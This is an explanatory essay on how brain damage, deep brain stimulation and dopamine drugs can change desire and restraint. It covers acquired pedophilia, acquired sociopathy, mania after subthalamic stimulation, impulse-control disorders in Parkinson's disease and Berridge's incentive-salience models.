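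The bigger problem is that a "no" may only mean that doctors found no evidence of an earlier interest. In at least three of the five patients with a known earlier interest, the evidence was that they had abused their own children decades before. Poeppl's patient came forward himself to a program that offered confidential treatment. A man who felt an attraction but always resisted it would have no history of abuse for doctors to find, and this is the kind of man the hidden-interest claim describes. If doctors discovered only half of the earlier interests, the true number would be 10 out of 26, and the share without one would fall to 62%.

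It is also unclear whether an earlier interest makes the behavior more likely after brain damage. The five known cases of earlier interest are 19% of the documented patients, well above the 5% upper estimate for men in general but slightly below the 21% in the older student survey.

Valproate, an epilepsy drug, considerably reduced Poeppl's patient's obsessive desire for child pornography. His symptoms returned when he stopped taking it and eased when he started again. The schoolteacher's case is striking because of a similar on-and-off pattern, but the doctors regarded this patient's attraction as lifelong. They could not tell whether the abnormal brain activity affected the attraction or only how obsessive it was, and the drug may have worked in some other way.

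### Losing judgment without gaining a desire

Frontal damage can change someone's life greatly without giving them an obvious new desire, as happened to a patient known as EVR. He was an accountant for a home-building firm, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until he had surgery for a brain tumor at 35. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This area is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex.

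EVR still performed normally on tests of thinking. But according to de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, he lost one job after another, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Eslinger and Damasio, the neurologists who described him in 1985, called his condition "acquired sociopathy". Unlike people who never learn to behave acceptably, he had learned how and had behaved that way for most of his life, but he no longer acted on what he knew.

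The published summaries of EVR's case mention no new desires, but they do report that he could take hours to decide where to have dinner. Someone whose only problem was weak restraint ought to decide quickly. Damage in this region seems to impair the weighing of options as well as restraint, so "disinhibition" is an incomplete description of what happened to him.

### Knowing that an act is wrong

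Some patients can say that an act is wrong and do it anyway. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues describe a 36-year-old man with multiple sclerosis who asked strangers sexually explicit questions and touched women's breasts. He recognized that this was wrong but said his urges were irresistible. According to The Hook, the schoolteacher similarly told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else.

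Other patients seem to lose the knowledge that their behavior is wrong. *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia* (Scarpazza, Pennati and Sartori, 2018) describes a man in his seventies with frontotemporal dementia who had twice touched boys in crowded public places. When the police arrested him, he had no idea that his behavior was serious. He also stole umbrellas from shops and could no longer understand the value of money. A second man, in his sixties, understood that his offense was wrong, but psychiatrists examined him nine months after surgeons had removed a large tumor, so nobody knows whether he understood this at the time of the offense. He still had trouble holding back automatic responses on tests, so at least by then, his self-control was impaired even though he knew the offense was wrong.

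A patient's understanding that his acts were wrong can also return. The Italian pediatrician from the previous section could not see what was wrong with his acts when he was arrested. But Camperio Ciani, Scarpazza and colleagues report in *Profiling acquired pedophilia* that he felt strong guilt after surgeons removed his tumor.

The patients who kept their moral knowledge offended anyway, so knowing a rule is not enough to make someone follow it. This counts against the idea that they offended because they no longer understood what they were doing, but it doesn't show that their restraint had failed. An "irresistible" urge could be an ordinary urge that met weak resistance, or a very strong urge, possibly from a newly created desire, that overwhelmed normal resistance.

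Whether a patient knows the attraction is wrong also affects how far to trust his history. A patient who sees nothing wrong with it has less reason than the schoolteacher had to deny having felt it before, so his denial should carry more weight. This is only a rough guide, because Mendez's professor, who was ill enough to eat from the garbage, still denied any sexual interest in children.

### Comparing offenders with and without known brain disease

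Camperio Ciani and colleagues looked for features that distinguish acquired pedophilia from the developmental kind, which has no known neurological cause. They first reviewed 22 published cases. None of the ten patients with information on planning had planned the offense, and of the 12 with information on concealment, only the schoolteacher had tried to hide it.

They then examined court files on 66 people in northern Italy convicted of sexual offenses against children aged 13 or younger. In seven of these cases, the trial had established a neurological cause. A clustering program divided the 66 cases into two groups by similarity, and all seven neurological cases were in the smaller group.

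| Feature | Larger group (41 people) | Smaller group (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Older than 50 | 20% | 64% |
| No planning | 29% | 80% |
| No attempt to hide the offense | 17% | 84% |
| Spontaneous confession | 2% | 40% |
| Sense of guilt | 0% | 32% |
| No earlier sexual offense | 51% | 100% |

If the seven had been assigned to the groups at random, the chance of all of them landing in the smaller group would be about one in 1,600. However, the 17 variables that the program used apparently included the neurological diagnosis, which would have made it more likely to group the seven together. The diagnosis probably did not dominate the result, because the seven were spread throughout the smaller group.

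Nobody had tested the other 59 offenders for brain disease. Camperio Ciani and colleagues speculate that the remaining 18 people in the smaller group had undiagnosed neurological conditions. Those 18 could also be older first-time offenders with healthy brains who acted on impulse when they had the chance.

The profile suggests poor impulse control, but it is little help in determining where the attraction came from. A man who had resisted an attraction to children since his teens and lost his restraint to dementia at 60 would also be over 50 with no criminal record, and his offense would probably be unplanned and unconcealed. The court files would look the same for a man with the same dementia whose attraction was completely new.

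### What the expert panel agreed on

The international panel behind the 2023 guidelines, *Acquired Pedophilia*, endorsed a similar profile. One group on the panel was 13 experts who had published cases. The other was the roughly 7% of 560 journal editors who agreed to take part. A statement needed at least 75% support in each group.

| Statement | Experts | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| It arises "de novo", in people who never showed such interests or urges before | 92.3% | 82.6% |
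| Most patients act with poor impulse control | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| It can involve an unselective choice of partner or general hypersexuality | 84.6% | 87% |
| It cannot be the only symptom of the brain disease | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Poor impulse control and poor moral judgment can occur separately | 92.3% | 82.7% |

The experts disagreed more about moral understanding. Only 53.9% accepted that most patients lack the judgment to see that their actions are wrong. When the organizers changed the statement to say that patients might have impaired moral judgment, 84.6% agreed.

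The experts voted for "de novo" onset, but the term seems to describe only what other people could see, because the guidelines also say that some patients admit to an earlier interest in children that they never acted on. In another statement, 84.6% of the experts agreed that whether a patient had a hidden earlier interest is scientifically interesting but legally unimportant, because courts should judge people on their behavior. That may be a reasonable legal position, but it leaves open whether the disease created the desire.

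The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 13 experts, 92.3% agreement means one person did not agree. The organizers' search had found only 25 offenders in the published literature, and the experts were the doctors and researchers who had written about such cases. Their agreement usefully summarizes clinical opinion but adds little evidence beyond the case reports.

### Why lost restraint does not explain the object

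The main objection to the general-disinhibition claim is that most disinhibited patients never behave sexually toward children. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues collected 85 cases of acquired sociopathy, and their short descriptions mention sexual behavior toward minors in only 11. Joyal's review reports it in two more of these patients, bringing the total to 13, or 15%. The rate among disinhibited patients in general is probably lower, since doctors are more likely to publish a case that involves a shocking crime. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues also note that some people with extensive damage to both frontal lobes never became antisocial.

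The shortage of women among patients with acquired pedophilia is another problem. Women made up 18 of the 85 patients with acquired sociopathy, or 21%. If disinhibition alone caused acquired pedophilia, we might expect about eight women among the 40 patients in Joyal's review who did not come from the 1947 report, but there was only one. The two reviews used different criteria, and women's offenses may be discovered less often, but a gap this large suggests that something besides lost restraint matters. Joyal raises the same problem and suggests that testosterone or damage to deeper structures might be involved. Attraction to children is also rarer in women, so the hidden-interest claim would predict such a gap.

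A defender of general disinhibition can reply that losing restraint releases whatever happens to tempt a particular person, so one patient steals, another gambles and a third offends sexually. This is reasonable, but it implies that the damage to restraint did not determine what the patient was drawn to. That could have come from a long-standing attraction, or from a weak one the patient had barely noticed. Opportunity may also matter. Where Camperio Ciani and colleagues could classify the victims' relationship to the patient, the victims were relatives in 8 of 19 published cases and strangers in 9. But opportunity alone cannot explain why Mendez's professor spent 18 months following children home from school in his car.

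### Temporal lobe surgery and a less selective drive

The raised-drive claim is instead that the damage widened the range of people and things that arouse the patient. Some of the evidence comes from surgery on the temporal lobes. In 1937 Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy described monkeys that had had both temporal lobes removed. Within three weeks of the operation, the animals became placid, put things in their mouths and showed altered sexual behavior, according to *The Klüver-Bucy Syndrome* (2017). The full syndrome is rare in humans, according to *Klüver-Bucy Syndrome After Bilateral Selective Damage of Amygdala and Its Cortical Connections*, but partial forms are more common.

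*Kluver-Bucy syndrome, hypersexuality, and the law* (Devinsky, Sacks and Devinsky, 2010) describes a 51-year-old man who developed a partial form of the syndrome after a second operation on his right temporal lobe for epilepsy. He first had more sex with his wife and masturbated more often, and only later downloaded child pornography. Oliver Sacks wrote in a later essay, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Oliver Sacks's Final Article*, that the man's appetite for food grew so much that his trousers went up three sizes in six months, and that he would get "stuck" playing the piano for eight or nine hours at a time.

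The man's existing sex life intensified first, which fits a general rise in sexual drive better than the release of one hidden interest. But in the toy model, a higher gain has no effect on something with no value, so a stronger drive alone would not create a new attraction. Unless the man already had some attraction to children, his arousal must also have become less selective.

Devinsky and colleagues suggest that the surgeons may have removed parts of the amygdala or nearby cortex that normally inhibit other emotional regions. Joyal similarly suggests that damage may disturb a general filter on behavior. The patient would then have lost the earlier kind of inhibition discussed in the schoolteacher's case, and so would not remember resisting.

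Joyal's table gives some support to this idea. Three patients with no known earlier interest in children also had sexual contact with animals after they became ill. A less selective drive explains this more simply than the coincidence of all three having hidden both interests. General disinhibition could also explain it if these patients would act on almost any passing impulse.

*Brain Disease and Criminality* (2011), a blog post about the epilepsy patient, reports that an antipsychotic and an antidepressant stopped his sexual obsessions, but his wife said they also "shut off his libido". If all his sexual interest disappeared, it is impossible to tell from his response to the drugs whether the interest in children was a separate desire.

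### What would decide between the claims

Doctors would need to measure arousal and self-control separately, before and after treatment. They could compare the patient's responses to children and to adults, and test his self-control on a neutral task, such as pressing a button quickly except when a stop signal appears. The table shows roughly what each claim predicts for a disease that doctors can reverse.

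| Claim | Response to children while ill | Response to children after treatment | Response to adults after treatment | Self-control on neutral tasks after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker restraint released a hidden interest | Strong | Still strong | Unchanged | Better |
| General disinhibition, with little specific interest | Weak | Still weak | Unchanged | Better |
| Sexual drive rose and became less selective | Raised, along with responses to much else | Weak | Lower | Unchanged |
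| The disease created a specific desire | Strong | Weak | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Patients may show a mixture of these patterns, such as the new attraction and weaker control proposed for the pediatrician. The most informative result would probably be a patient who still responded strongly to children after recovering his self-control, because that response should fade if the damage had created the desire or raised his sex drive. Doctors would have to keep the dose of any libido-lowering drugs constant or test patients who were not taking them.

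The tests are a weak point. The expert panel considered a test that uses reaction times to measure automatic associations, to show that an attraction had begun late in life. Even after the organizers explained the test, only 69.2% of the experts and 56.5% of the editors supported it, short of the 75% threshold. Joyal suggests asking about sexual fantasies, which case reports seldom mention. If a patient who offended said he had never fantasized about children, and was telling the truth, that would favor disinhibition over a new or hidden attraction.

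Planned brain surgery offers a better opportunity for research than a criminal case because doctors can question patients beforehand. Acquired pedophilia is too rare for such a study to include many cases, but heightened sexuality is more common. Mendez and colleagues cite a study in which 8.3% of patients with right-sided strokes had an increased libido, compared with 4.4% of those with left-sided strokes. Researchers could ask epilepsy patients confidential questions about a wide range of sexual interests before and after temporal lobe surgery, to see whether those who became hypersexual also became less selective.

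## The view that stimulation and dopamine turn up wanting in general

Parkinson's disease offers better evidence than acquired pedophilia because many thousands of patients take dopamine drugs or have an implanted stimulator, and their doctors can adjust the treatment. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Others become manic, meaning they are elated or irritable, talk fast, sleep little and pursue plans with unusual energy. According to the raised-wanting view, both changes happen because rewards in general attract these patients more strongly.

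### Mania after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus

Estimates of how often stimulation causes mania vary widely. *Underlying Neurobiology and Clinical Correlates of Mania* (Chopra, Tye and colleagues, 2012) cites a review of almost 1,400 patients in which 4% became manic or mildly manic. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (Seritan and colleagues, 2021) found that stimulation had raised the mood of 9 of 82 patients (11%). All 82 had seen the clinic's psychiatrist, so the figure may overstate the risk among stimulation patients in general. *Mania induced by STN-DBS* (Prange, Lin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem because it covers 111 consecutive patients who were followed for a year. Eighteen of them (16.2%) became manic, and 17 of the 18 were men.

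The episodes depended on where the current went. An electrode has several contacts, one above another, and doctors choose which ones deliver current. In Seritan and colleagues' cases, the mood changes began during or soon after a change of settings, usually when the lower contacts were active. One 65-year-old man became giddy and restless within hours when doctors used a low contact, but not when they used a higher one. He tolerated the low contact when they raised its voltage slowly.

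Prange and colleagues linked mania to electrode contacts in the lower inner part of the subthalamic nucleus in 15 of their 18 patients. Twelve of the 18 recovered within a month as doctors moved the stimulation upward, but the doctors also cut dopamine drugs and gave 12 patients an antipsychotic. Chopra and colleagues' review of 17 published cases helps to separate the effect of moving the stimulation from the effects of the drug changes. Fourteen patients had electrodes in the lower inner part, and the mania ended in 12 of them after doctors moved the stimulation up and outward, with no other change to the stimulation in nine of the 12. In five patients, doctors could bring the mania on with one contact and end it with another.

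Mania may sometimes come from stimulating tissue near the subthalamic nucleus rather than the nucleus itself. In those five patients, nine of the ten contacts that provoked mania were in the substantia nigra, a neighboring region that contains dopamine cells. Chopra and colleagues also suggest that current may spread to a bundle of dopamine fibers that passes close to the nucleus. In pigs, stimulating the subthalamic nucleus released dopamine in the striatum, and the amount increased as experimenters raised the voltage from 3 to 7 volts. Dopamine release is therefore a plausible way for stimulation to turn up wanting in general, although nobody measured dopamine in the manic patients.

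For *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues filmed one of Seritan's patients, a 73-year-old man, while they changed his stimulator settings. They tested him six hours after his morning medication to limit its influence. On the mood scale they used, lower scores mean a better mood.

| Setting | Mood score | Excitement (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
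| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| Low contact on the right raised to 3.5 volts | 43 | 3–4 |
| Low contact on the left added at 2.5 volts | −4 | 5 |
| Right contact reduced to 2.8 volts | −3 | 4 |
| Usual settings again | 46 | 3 |

When his doctors turned on the left contact, the patient felt ecstatic, paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed a female examiner by the leg. They had previously blamed the right electrode. The new test suggests that the left one was responsible, although they never tested the left electrode with the right one off. He had reacted to similar settings before, so expectation may also have contributed. Current from the right electrode reached the emotional part of the nucleus to a similar extent without changing his mood much, so stimulating that part is apparently not enough to cause mania.

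Coutinho and colleagues report that after an earlier episode, in which he grabbed a waitress, the man described both wanting and not wanting to do such things. He had evidently not lost all sense of what he ought to do. But this conflict would feel the same whether his urge had grown stronger or his ability to resist it had weakened. He had also become hypersexual once before the operation, after his dopamine drugs were increased, so the stimulation was not the first treatment to have this effect.

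Other patients' behavior partly fits the raised-wanting view. One of Seritan's patients, a 73-year-old man, spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease online and believed that he would solve it. He already had reason to care about the disease, but he now pursued it much harder than before. Raised wanting doesn't explain the behavior of another man as well. He mainly became irritable, and he punched and broke his computer screen when it malfunctioned.

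Mania seems to involve more pleasure as well as more wanting. Chopra and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 patients reported more positive feelings while watching film clips when the current went to lower contacts than when it went to higher ones. Someone who enjoys things more has a good reason to pursue them, so a manic patient's enthusiasm by itself is not evidence of wanting.

### A mania that outlasted the current

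In the filmed case, the symptoms stopped when the settings changed back, but *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor whose symptoms continued after stimulation stopped. His depression and anxiety lifted as soon as his stimulator was first turned on. He and his wife were delighted, and for nine months he was cheerful, talkative and sometimes short-tempered. He reported no new impulsive or addictive behavior.

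His doctors then activated a second contact on the right electrode because his left side still moved poorly. About a week after he left the hospital, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come back for an adjustment. Police later stopped him for dangerous driving, and psychiatrists found him severely manic, with delusions that his doctors were conspiring with senior police officers. He also threatened to kill his wife.

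When the doctors switched the device off, his movement symptoms returned immediately, but the mania continued for six weeks despite lithium and an antipsychotic. The doctors later restarted the stimulation and gradually returned it to its earlier level, and he stayed well. He never accepted that he had been ill.

Before surgery, this man could not tolerate levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine, or two other Parkinson's drugs, because they caused nausea. He seems to have been taking no dopamine drugs when the gambling began, so his case is unusually good evidence that stimulation can bring out an interest in gambling without medication. But the report does not record how much he cared about gambling before, and the interest appeared as part of a severe mania.

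The persistence also complicates the on-off reasoning from the schoolteacher's case. If a symptom stops when the current is turned off, the current probably caused it, but stimulation may also have started a symptom that continues. The report attributes the persistence to changes that months of stimulation had made in the circuits. In the toy model, the gain could stay high after whatever raised it was gone.

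*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a Dutch patient whose mania did respond to changes in his stimulation settings. He was 62 and had had stimulation for three years when doctors admitted him. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer had not helped. When doctors adjusted the current, his mood, insight and judgment returned to normal, but he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that relieved the mania and still let him move.

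The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off and a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but with a body that worked acceptably. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off. In that state he chose to have it on, and they committed him to the ward as he wished.

He accepted the mania because he wanted to be able to move, not because he wanted the manic life of spending and grand plans. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes asking patients about important treatment choices once with the device on and once with it off. Researchers could use the same method to study how stimulation affects desires, by asking patients in both states to rate how much they want to do each activity on a long list. A general rise in wanting should raise most of the ratings and leave their order much the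 same, while a new desire should move one activity up the list.

### Gambling, shopping, sex and eating after surgery

An impulse-control disorder is compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating that harms the person. In most studies, these disorders became less common after surgery. We would expect them to become more common if stimulation turned up wanting in most patients.

Santin, Voulleminot and colleagues, in *Impact of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders*, followed 217 patients at several French hospitals from before surgery until a year afterwards. Before surgery, 23 of them (10.6%) had an impulse control disorder. According to the German guideline by Witt, Levin and colleagues (2024), *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, 22 of the 23 had recovered completely a year later, but eight other patients had developed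 a disorder. That leaves nine patients with a disorder, or 4.1%, so the overall rate fell by more than half despite the new cases.

However, Santin and colleagues write that 95.6% of the existing cases (22 of 23) "improved", which does not necessarily mean that they recovered. If all 22 still had a disorder, the total would be 23 + 8 = 31 patients, or 14.3%, and the rate would have risen. This is unlikely, since they describe the overall result as a regression of the disorders, but 4.1% is the lowest figure compatible with their summary.

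The eight new patients were more likely than the rest to have been apathetic before surgery. This is surprising if treatment amplifies what people already want, because apathetic patients appear to want little. One possible explanation is that doctors hesitate to cut dopamine drugs in someone who already lacks motivation. Another is that apathy had hidden the patients' interests without erasing them. Santin and colleagues see apathy and impulse-control disorders as opposite ends of one continuum, and patients whose disorders improved also tended to become more apathetic.

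Unlike mania, the disorders did not depend on which contacts were active or how strong the stimulation was. But most of the active contacts were in the part of the nucleus that controls movement, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect from stimulating the emotional part.

Other studies report very different numbers. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* pooled 12 studies with 582 patients and found that the share of patients with a disorder fell from 28% before surgery to 6% afterwards. There were 38 new cases, but most were transient, and only 32 patients had a disorder at follow-up. A study that checks patients only once, a year after surgery, would miss many of the new cases.

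*Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders* found the opposite trend in the charts of 159 patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the pallidum. Only two of seven existing disorders resolved, and 17 patients developed a new one. The number of patients with a disorder rose from 7 to 22, or from 4.4% to 13.8%. The starting rate is suspiciously low for patients with Parkinson's disease, so some of the new disorders may be old ones that nobody had recorded. In a Swedish survey by Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, only 49% of patients with such behaviors had told the staff treating them.

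Averages can also hide improvement in some patients and worsening in others. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* tracked 55 patients for six months. Impulsive and compulsive behavior clearly improved in 29.1% of them and clearly worsened in 27.3%. Stiep, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues found in *Impulse Control Disorders Following Bilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that 11.8% of patients in the American INTREPID trial had worsened by more than five points on a rating scale after a year.

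### Separating the drugs from the current

The main reason for the improvement is probably that doctors reduce dopamine drugs after surgery, usually by about 50% according to Witt and colleagues. Dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, matter most. Some of them act especially strongly on a type of receptor that is important in the brain's reward system. Santin and colleagues' patients reduced their average daily dose of agonists from 309.8 to 109.3 milligrams. This reduction was the main cause of their improvement, although the statistical evidence was borderline (P = 0.05).

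Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest survey of these drugs' effects in 2010. They interviewed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that they selected the patients at random from scheduled visits. According to HealthDay's *Parkinson's Drugs Tied to Compulsive Behaviors* (2010), 13.6% had an impulse-control disorder. Compulsive shopping affected 5.7%, gambling 5%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behavior 3.5%.

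About 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had a disorder, compared with 7% of the others. MDedge reported earlier results from the same survey, in which all four behaviors were two to three times as common among patients on agonists. A single drug effect on rewards in general would explain this better than four separate new desires.

The survey could not prove that the drugs were responsible, because doctors had not assigned them at random and tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who are at higher risk anyway. But the disorders tend to improve when patients stop the drugs. Witt and colleagues cite one study in which 80% of patients recovered after a dose reduction and all recovered after stopping. In another study, up to half of the patients still had symptoms a year after stopping, and 30% still did after two years.

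The disorders can persist after a patient stops taking an agonist. If the drug increased wanting only while it was in the body, they should end within days. Their persistence suggests that repeated experience under the drug also changes what a person has learned to value, or that the dopamine system stays oversensitive. Robinson and Berridge argue that addictive drugs cause this kind of lasting oversensitivity. After three years of gambling in casinos while on an agonist, a patient may stop treatment and return to a normal level of wanting in general, but still value gambling much more than before because of what they learned.

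The EARLYSTIM trial is the best comparison of patients with and without stimulation. It randomly assigned 251 fairly young patients with early movement complications to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone, and followed them for two years. Deuschl, Houeto and Krack (2018), among others, analyzed the effects on behavior. Behavioral outcomes were better overall in the stimulation group, and Witt and colleagues report that these patients had fewer of the behaviors that doctors associate with too much dopamine.

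This result counts strongly against the idea that stimulation usually makes people compulsive. But the trial compared two complete treatments, and treatment with stimulation normally includes lower drug doses. If, to use invented numbers, cutting the drugs lowered the gain by 2 and stimulation raised it by 0.5, the gain would fall by 1.5 overall and stimulation would look beneficial. To isolate the effect of the current, researchers would have to switch it on and off while keeping the drug dose fixed. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the patients and doctors also knew who had stimulation, and the manufacturer paid for the trial.

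Some researchers think the stimulation itself may help relieve addictions. *Impact of Deep Brain Stimulation on Addictive Behaviors* (2024) followed 12 patients, nine of whom were compulsive gamblers. All 12 were free of their addictions six months after surgery, but three of the gamblers had relapsed by 12 months. According to the paper, lower drug doses are unlikely to fully explain the recoveries, because most patients had been taking little or no dopamine agonist to begin with. But their total dose of dopamine drugs did fall, and there was no comparison group. One gambler became worse than before surgery although his drugs and stimulation settings hadn't changed since his recovery, so something else in his life may have contributed.

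However, *Impulse control behaviours in patients with Parkinson's disease* (2015) suggests that compulsive eating may be specifically related to stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus.

### How hard patients will work for a reward

Counting cases of impulse control disorders cannot distinguish stronger wanting from weaker restraint, because either can lead someone to gamble. Measuring how much effort people will make for a reward is more informative. In *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of a tree bearing between 1 and 15 apples, each worth about one US cent. To pick the apples, they had to squeeze a handle for at least two seconds with a force between 10% and 80% of their maximum grip. They could accept or refuse each of 180 offers.

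Ten patients took the test before surgery and again about four months later, and another 33 took it once after long-term stimulation. Patients with an impulse-control disorder were more willing to accept offers that required a lot of effort, as we'd expect if they wanted the rewards more. It's harder to see why weak restraint would make someone squeeze a handle at 80% of their strength for a few cents, though it might make them accept an offer too quickly.

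Stimulation, by contrast, was associated with faster decisions, but the ten patients accepted 82.2% of offers both before and after surgery. This matches Herz and colleagues' view that the subthalamic nucleus gives people more time to decide. Amstutz and colleagues also cite a small experiment in which patients were faster, and less sensitive to both effort and reward, with the current on than with it off. A general rise in wanting should have made them more sensitive to reward.

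The result does not rule out that stimulation increases wanting. The ten patients' total dose of dopamine drugs fell by 57% between the two tests, which should have made them less willing to work, and stimulation might have offset this. Amstutz and colleagues corrected for drug dose statistically, but ten patients are too few for the correction to be reliable. In addition, most patients receive stimulation in the movement part of the nucleus, and the effect might differ in people whose current reaches the part associated with mania.

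Dopamine drugs probably increase wanting. The evidence that stimulation does too comes mostly from cases of mania, in which mood and restraint also change.

### A formula for wanting

Jun Zhang, Kent Berridge and colleagues turned the idea of adjustable wanting into mathematics in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). "Incentive salience" is their technical term for wanting. Older models of learning give each cue a stored value, which changes only when the animal has a new experience of the reward. Zhang and colleagues added a factor for the animal's present state, such as hunger or the effect of a drug, which can change a cue's pull immediately. In simplified notation, the formula is:

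wanting = f(r, κ) + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue directly signals, and κ (kappa) is the present state. V is the stored value of whatever comes next, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, discounts V because it lies in the future. In the simplest version, f multiplies r by κ, so κ has the same role as the gain in the toy model. A κ of 1 leaves the learned value unchanged, a higher κ strengthens the cue's pull, and a lower κ weakens it.

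Suppose a gambler has learned to value a slot-machine session at 10, and γ is 0.8. A casino billboard signals no immediate reward, so its pull is 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. The sound of the machines at the door signals the reward directly, so its pull is 10. If a drug raises κ from 1 to 3, the sound's pull rises to 3 × 10 = 30, but the billboard's stays at 8. On this model, extra dopamine should therefore cause the most trouble when the reward is close at hand. A patient might sincerely plan at breakfast to avoid the casino, then find it almost impossible to walk past the machines.

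Zhang and colleagues based this feature on recordings from rats that had learned to expect sugar after a sequence of two cues. When the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine systems with drugs, neurons in a reward region responded much more to the cue just before the sugar, while their response to the earlier cue changed little.

Multiplication cannot turn dislike into desire, because a higher κ makes something with a negative value more repellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a second version of f, which adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value. The table compares the two versions using invented values and a κ of 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3.

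| Cue | Learned value | Multiplied by 20 | With log 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite food | 2 | 40 | 5 |
| Light that announces nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Disgustingly salty water | −2 | −40 | 1 |

Adding can make an animal pursue something it has always avoided, but if it applied to everything, the animal would also chase the meaningless light. The second version therefore makes sense only for a state that concerns one kind of reward, such as a shortage of salt, and then the formula no longer describes a rise in wanting in general.

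### Rats that pursued what they had disliked

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this kind of reversal in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). (Berridge's coauthor on addiction is a different Robinson, Terry.) They trained rats to expect a squirt of sugar water in the mouth when one metal lever appeared, and a squirt of water more than twice as salty as the sea when another did. The rats approached the sugar lever and shrank away from the salt lever.

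The experimenters then gave the rats injections that caused a severe salt shortage, which the animals had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went up to it at once and sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever. Their only memories of the salty water were unpleasant, and they had not tasted it since the injections, so they could not have learned that it would now taste good.

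This is a clear case of an animal wanting something it had never liked. It is also the most direct evidence that a change in the body's state can make an animal pursue something new immediately, without learning anything new about the reward. In one sense, it supports the created-desire view more than the raised-wanting view, because the change was specific to salt.

But the rats' appetite for salt depended on an inborn mechanism. Many mammals have one that makes them seek salt when they need it, and the injections activated it for the first time, so the rats had never had to resist this desire before. A disease could similarly activate an inborn motive that a person had never felt. However, the brain probably has no inborn mechanism for playing slot machines, and there is no good evidence of one for sexual interest in children.

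In *The Central Amygdala Recruits Mesocorticolimbic Circuitry for Pursuit of Reward or Pain* (2020), Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Kent Berridge made cells in the central part of rats' amygdalas sensitive to light. They then put a rod in the cage that gave rats a painful electric shock when they touched it. Ordinary rats learned to keep away. Other rats had their amygdalas stimulated by a laser whenever they touched the rod, and they went back and shocked themselves repeatedly. They also began to pursue cues associated with the shocks.

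In related experiments in the same laboratory, the stimulation by itself had little or no appeal, which suggests that the rats did not put up with the pain because they found the stimulation pleasant. The stimulation seems to have made the object in front of the rat attractive. When the researchers paired it with either sugar or cocaine, the rats came to pursue that reward and neglect the other. The circumstances also mattered, since the same stimulation increased fear when the rats were learning to expect a shock they could not avoid.

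Rats have an inborn appetite for salt but not for electric shocks, so the rod experiment is better evidence than the salt experiment that brain stimulation can make an animal pursue something with no previous positive value. A simple rise in gain would have made the rod more repellent. However, the laser came on at particular moments, and this timing determined what the rats pursued. A patient's stimulator runs all day, so it does not single out one object in the same way.

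### Ordinary rewards and unusual ones

If treatment multiplies the values a patient already has, that would explain why Parkinson's treatments so often lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sex. Many people already enjoy these things, which all offer quick rewards and plenty of cues. The view also predicts that a patient's compulsion will build on an earlier interest, and Wolfschlag and colleagues' survey supports this. They asked 43 patients to rate six behaviors as they had been before treatment, after six months of treatment and at present. On average, the patients remembered each behavior as mild before treatment. Hobbies, sex, shopping and eating had the highest ratings, and most of the behaviors later became more severe.

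The evidence is weaker than it looks, because patients had to remember how they had behaved years earlier. Someone who has become a compulsive shopper may reinterpret earlier, ordinary shopping as a sign of the compulsion. Some patients also reported symptoms only after treatment had begun, which can't be seen in the average.

In Weintraub's survey, nearly 4% of patients had two or more of the four disorders, about three times the 1.2% expected if the disorders occurred independently. So the behaviors tend to occur together, as they should if the drugs turn up wanting for many rewards at once. A general loss of restraint would have the same effect, but Amstutz and colleagues' finding about effort favors increased wanting as the explanation.

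About 70% of the affected patients had only one disorder. The toy model predicts this when the rise in gain is moderate, even though the gain applies to every desire. Suppose a patient values gambling at 1 and shopping at 0.6, and has a restraint of 2. At a gain of 2.5, gambling scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the patient gambles. Shopping scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it stays under control. At a high enough gain, the patient would lose control of both. Doctors could test this by checking whether patients tend to develop a second compulsion as their dose increases, and whether it is usually their second-strongest earlier interest.

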